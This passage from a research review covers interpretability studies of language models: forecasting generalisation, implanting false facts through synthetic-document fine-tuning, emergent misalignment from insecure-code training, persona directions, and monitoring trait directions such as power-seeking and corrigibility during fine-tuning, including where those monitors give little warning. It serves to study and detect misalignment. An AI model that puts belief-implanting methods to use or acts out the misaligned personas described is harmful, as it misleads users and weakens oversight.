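Another simplification had the opposite error, slightly overstating how well the original model generalises. When Friedman and colleagues forced the attention head to attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model behaved like the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in training. A simplification that works on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore may not work on another.

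The strongest directions captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. This was often enough for familiar strings, but harder cases depended on finer distinctions that accounted for less of the variation in the activations, as the hard feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

The problem also appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying a head changed more predictions in unfamiliar programming languages than in Java. For one head that helped to copy names from earlier in the code, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such gap. Friedman and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, but researchers can do so by replacing activations with reconstructions on unfamiliar inputs and counting how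 many predictions change.

### Reading activations without intervening

In the CHIVE study, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose tools on behaviour that researchers had not planted. They used an AI agent to find odd responses to real prompts and test which edits changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

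The study turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some trials, it could also examine the model's activations with one of three tools:

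- a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations

None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when two other companies' models made the predictions, and when the researchers tried to find better ways of using the tools. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. When it was true that one caused the other, the natural-language autoencoder's output included that causal link only 0.6% of the time.

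This doesn't contradict the success of counterfactual simulation. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Huang and colleagues relied on interventions and started with a proposed algorithm for each task. The CHIVE result also compares predictions about prompt edits, so it doesn't test whether an internal measure can identify which model or checkpoint generalises best.

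Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide a behaviour. These hidden behaviours can leave unusual concepts in the activations, whereas an ordinary feature of the prompt often causes a natural mistake. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they tested were fairly simple, and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until someone shows this.

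### Why measures that rise together can mislead

Predictions across checkpoints have a problem of their own. Many quantities rise as a model trains, so a measure can correlate strongly with generalisation even if the two are otherwise unrelated. In this invented example, both follow a straight upward trend with small fluctuations:

| Training step | Internal measure | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | Measure minus its trend | Accuracy minus its trend |
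|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.52 | 39% | +0.02 | −1 |
| 40,000 | 0.59 | 52% | −0.01 | +2 |
| 60,000 | 0.68 | 60% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 0.79 | 68% | −0.01 | −2 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 81% | +0.02 | +1 |

The measure and the accuracy have a correlation of 0.99. After subtracting their trends over training, the correlation is exactly zero, so an unusually high measure for a given step does not help predict whether accuracy is also unusually high. The number of training steps would have predicted the accuracy just as well.

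The partial correlation does this subtraction in one formula. If M is the measure, A the accuracy and t the training step, it is

r(M, A | t) = (r_MA − r_Mt · r_At) / √((1 − r_Mt²)(1 − r_At²))

This version removes only straight-line trends. Learning usually slows over time, so researchers may need to use the logarithm of the training step or fit a curve. They can also compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, which removes a steady trend but makes measurement noise more prominent.

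Controlling for loss requires more than one training run, because step and loss are closely correlated within a single run. Researchers could fit one formula that predicts accuracy from step and loss, and another that also includes the internal measure. The measure is useful for forecasting if the second formula makes smaller errors on runs that were not used to fit either formula. This test needs entire held-out runs, because neighbouring checkpoints in the same run are very similar. A more direct test is to compare checkpoints that have the same loss but come from different runs, and check whether the measure predicts which one generalises better.

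Controlling for loss can also hide part of a broader concept's effect on generalisation if the concept lowers the loss too. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss shows how much the measure adds to a forecast based on loss, but it doesn't establish whether the concept helps the network generalise.

Howe's forecasts of induction are less open to the shared-trend objection because Howe compared the timing of the change between runs. Within a single run, the most informative checkpoints are those where generalisation goes against the trend, such as when OLMo3-32B temporarily stopped solving calculations that broke a count.

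### Predicting the scores of later checkpoints

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict benchmark results for models still in training. Their best probe is a small transformer that receives activations from every layer as the model processes a question. It predicts how often the model will answer correctly, without the model having to generate any answers. Once trained, the probe cut the time needed to evaluate a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B from about 47 minutes to 3.

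At step 800,000, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for predictions based on the model's loss on each question. A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the final checkpoint, and a probe for Apertus-8B transferred across checkpoints about as well.

An AUROC here measures how well the probe ranks questions within one checkpoint, so these scores don't show that it can predict which checkpoint is better. Many questions that are hard early in training remain hard later, and a probe that had learned only their difficulty could keep a high AUROC while missing every change in the model. Giving a predictor only the text of the questions would show how much of the score comes from difficulty. The test questions also came from the benchmarks used to train the probes, so the probes were tested on a changed model but only on familiar kinds of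 question.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that broke the usual upward trend, by adding random noise to the model's weights:

| Version of the step-800,000 checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.789 |
| Less noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.776 |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.760 |

The probe correctly predicted a decline, but with more noise it predicted a fall of 6 points when the real one was more than 20. Its AUROC hardly changed, so it could still rank questions well even when it predicted the model's overall performance poorly. Random damage to the weights may also differ from the changes that occur in ordinary training.

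### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict how fine-tuning a model on one subject would affect other subjects. They gave the model maths problems with and without worked examples in the prompt, and selected the 100 SAE features that changed most between the two. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning on maths.

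For each other subject, they then added worked examples from that subject to the prompt and measured how much the selected features changed:

score = Σ average of (h_j with examples − h_j without examples)², summed over the selected features j

Here h_j is the strength of feature j. Fine-tuning should affect a subject more if it changes features that the subject also uses.

In three models fine-tuned on 817 maths problems, the score correlated above 0.7 with the size of the performance change across subjects. A direct prediction from activations showed no meaningful correlation. The score's correlation was also above 0.7 when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on programming problems (0.77) and on conversations about health (0.71).

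The score predicts how much performance will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. After the maths fine-tuning, performance fell in nearly every subject. The reported correlations for the maths experiments use only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to make a relationship look stronger. For example, with normally distributed data and a true correlation of 0.5, keeping only the top and bottom quarters would raise the correlation to about 0.62.

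A simpler forecast, made without an SAE, might be as accurate. In Qwen, performance fell most in engineering (9.8%), chemistry (6.4%) and physics (5.2%), and by only 0.2% in law. Someone who expected maths training to affect subjects with many calculations would have guessed much of this pattern, but not the fall of only 2.9% on maths questions.

The forecast failed when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, because the worked examples no longer identified the right features. The correlation was strong again when they used the features that had changed during training, but finding those features requires training the model first.

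## How deeply does fine-tuning instil a fact or a trait?

Pretraining covers so many subjects that researchers can rarely tell which texts taught a model a concept, or when. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test because researchers choose the new material, keep a copy of the original model, and can add something the model didn't already contain, such as a false fact. Any difference between the two copies must come from the added training. However, the training may have changed the representation, how the model turns that representation into answers, or both, as Laubrock found for negated statements.

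### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. They sorted the facts by plausibility:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
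| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three methods:

- **Prompting** states the fact in the model's instructions and leaves the weights alone. The study used the most effective of 20 prompts written by another AI model.
- **Mechanistic editing** changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.
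- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** trains the model on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true. The study mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts.

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They measure it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the belief persists when the model is challenged, for example by a warning that it has just been trained on something false, or in a four-turn debate with another model. The third measure is whether the activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

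For the third measure, they trained a truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to questions about the implanted fact. The method succeeded on a question only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the correct answer false. A probe that labelled each answer at random would do this 25% of the time.

They also ran a stricter test, called adversarial probing, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the one left out. Without the implanted true facts, a probe could succeed by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

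| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the fact in related tasks? | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Does the fact survive challenges? | Often not | No | Mostly, but less often for egregious errors |
| Does the standard probe label it true? | Mostly, except for egregious errors | Much less often | Mostly, except for egregious errors |
| Does it escape the adversarial probe? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes for all events after the training data ends and three of five earlier events, but mostly not for the others |

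Behaviour and probes agreed most closely for plausible facts implanted by training on documents. But events after the training data ends are an easy case, because the model had never learned what really happened. Even before fine-tuning, the model often preferred the false version, because the real events were surprising.

In prompted models, the standard probe labelled most of the implanted claims true, but the models often abandoned those claims under pressure. The probe may have been measuring what counts as true in the conversation, which a prompt can change without changing what the model learned in training.

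After document training, by contrast, the models defended most of the subtle errors, but the adversarial probe could still identify them as false. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the models disbelieved the errors. When they examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have picked up a quirk of the documents.

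When the adversarial probe fails to detect a fact, this shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 facts doesn't work for that one. A different test might still distinguish the fact from genuine knowledge.

The models did not always behave consistently. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the implanted facts, and the model switched between the implanted fact and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

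Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly increased its use of the fact in indirect tasks, so a test made up only of direct questions would have missed this increase in depth.

They also trained separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically learned the false facts somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious ones needed more. These are behavioural results from finished models, so they don't show whether the truth encoding changed before the answers did.

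### A strong signal on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change activations on text about other subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for this in 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on false facts. It ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and its original, and computed the average difference

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

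at each of the first five tokens, using the middle layer. To interpret δ, the study inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. Depending on the models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject, although the web texts were not. An AI agent with these results, plus text generated by adding δ to the activations, identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five test prompts. Without them, an agent with 50 prompts managed 39%.

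An intervention suggested that this clear signal reflected overfitting rather than a deep grasp of the subject. The researchers replaced the part of each activation along δ with its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift was helping there. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift was doing harm. In a Gemma model, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it also rose when they replaced other directions. A constant shift towards baking lowers the loss when every training document is about baking, even though it is unhelpful on other text.

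Suppose that fine-tuning shifts two models' activations by 5 along a baking direction when they process text about cakes. On all other text, the first model's activations shift by 4 and the second's don't shift, so δ measured on that text has a length of 4 for the first model and 0 for the second, although both changed equally on the subject they were trained on.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal. One ordinary text for every ten documents greatly reduced it, and with two for every document, adding δ hardly made the output more like the training data. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially the Llama model.

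Slocum and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakened both the signal and the implanted fact. But when they kept 8,000 documents and added ordinary text, the signal fell while the model continued to favour the false fact. Someone who had varied only the number of documents might therefore have mistaken δ for a measure of how deeply the fact was implanted.

The traces study also found little or no such signal after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, so results from narrowly fine-tuned models may not apply to assistants trained in the usual way.

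### Directions for traits

A trait such as dishonesty or recklessness affects answers on many subjects, so researchers can train it in one subject and look for it in others. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to measure traits in 2025, called persona vectors. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes it, they recorded a model's activations while prompts told it to show a trait and while other prompts told it to suppress the trait. The difference gives a direction d. The movement of a fine-tuned model along it is

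Δs = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · d

where h̄ is the average activation on a fixed set of prompts or responses. Chen and colleagues found that these movements predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Adding d to the activations also strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another use, in which developers compare individual training examples with the original model's activations along d and flag the examples likely to shift a trait.

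The link between movement along a trait direction and behaviour may come partly from the text being measured. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the further activations lay along an "evil" direction, the more strongly the model expressed the trait. But these activations came from the model's own responses, so they would partly reflect the malicious words already written. Measuring activations before the model begins to answer avoids this influence.

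Much of the work on traits concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after this kind of training. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

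Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. The feature became substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the feature gives early warning as the share of bad data increases, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does so during training.

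The directions can exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from early in pretraining could still strengthen the corresponding traits in the finished assistant. This supports Wang and colleagues' proposal that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies one that would give such advice, which also affects the model's other answers.

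Misaligned models may not all share one direction. Earlier work found that directions from models trained on different bad data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A direction that works for one kind of training may therefore not measure the trait after another.

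### Removing a direction during training

A model fine-tuned on bad medical answers could fit them equally well by becoming a reckless adviser on everything or by learning to be wrong only about medicine. *Where is the Mind?* cites evidence that the broad change is easier to learn, because adjusting a persona direction lowers the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to block the broad change. It ablates a chosen direction at every training step, so the model can't use that direction to fit the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the method cut misalignment about tenfold. Casademunt and colleagues found the directions by comparing the original model with a misaligned one, so their approach requires producing a misaligned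 model first.

Nadaf instead looked for the directions before any such training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, differences in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf then removed the main directions of difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice.

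| Directions removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| The persona directions | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions | 27.5% |

Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them from a fine-tuned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The directions therefore seem to matter more for acquiring the trait than for showing it afterwards, although removing them after training may be a weaker intervention.

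The ablation removed the model's wrong answers about medicine along with its broader bad behaviour. The score for the bad behaviour it had been trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf warns that the ablation may have removed the model's capacity to portray a bad character at all. The experiment shows that these directions affect what the model learns, but it doesn't separate narrow learning from broad.

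Other ways of discouraging a trait have failed. Nadaf reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction during training, the model represented the trait along other directions. Anyone measuring only the penalised direction would then wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had not instilled the trait. Nadaf also cites a study in which pushing the activations away from a persona direction, instead of ablating it, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

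### Following a trait through fine-tuning

Most of these results come from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, or finished models trained on different data. The work on persona vectors from pretraining is an exception, but it tracks them only before fine-tuning begins. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning can show whether the narrow behaviour and the broad trait develop together.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested the behaviour of models at checkpoints as they learned to write insecure code. In the seven runs that became broadly misaligned, the models had learned most of the narrow coding task first, an average of 93% by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The study didn't measure activations, so a trait direction could have started to move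 earlier.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked such directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They extracted directions for seven traits from each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far it had moved along each direction at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer.

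They used runs on four datasets to fit a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| What the prediction used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
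| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits mattered. The number of training steps could not explain the result either, because a third of the test runs never became dangerous.

However, the alarm gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before misaligned behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. The method can make it unnecessary to test behaviour at every checkpoint, but it usually detects the trait no earlier than those tests would.

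Harmless fine-tuning moved the models along these directions too. Nghiem and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and the other with sensible ones. In the Llama model, the harmless training produced 72% as much movement as the dangerous training, but at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after any harmless run, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after the dangerous runs. The size of the movement alone was therefore misleading, but the pattern of movement across the seven traits still separated most checkpoints correctly.

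How well the formula works also depends on how the training changes the model. The main runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the movement levelled off within 10 steps, compared with roughly 60 for LoRA, and the formula missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning.

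Less specific measures have done worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated between training that misaligned a model and training that realigned it. The similarity between successive versions of the LoRA weights and the size of the gradients only sometimes changed when the model's behaviour did. The weights seemed to drift back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

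Even a good forecast may reveal little about the trait itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be. Similarly, Nadaf found that the first training step's estimated effect on different groups of prompts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preference for misaligned answers had moved up to 375 steps later. But most of this correlation arose because the preference was easier to shift on some prompts than on others, whatever the training data.

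Testing a trait across contexts would measure its spread more directly. At each checkpoint, researchers could fit a direction that separates reckless from careful medical advice, then test whether it also separates reckless from careful financial advice and answers to everyday questions. If the direction worked only on medical advice at first and later in all three contexts, the encoding would have become broader. If it worked in all three from the start, fine-tuning would have changed how strongly the model expresses an existing trait. Measuring movement along one fixed direction might not distinguish these cases.
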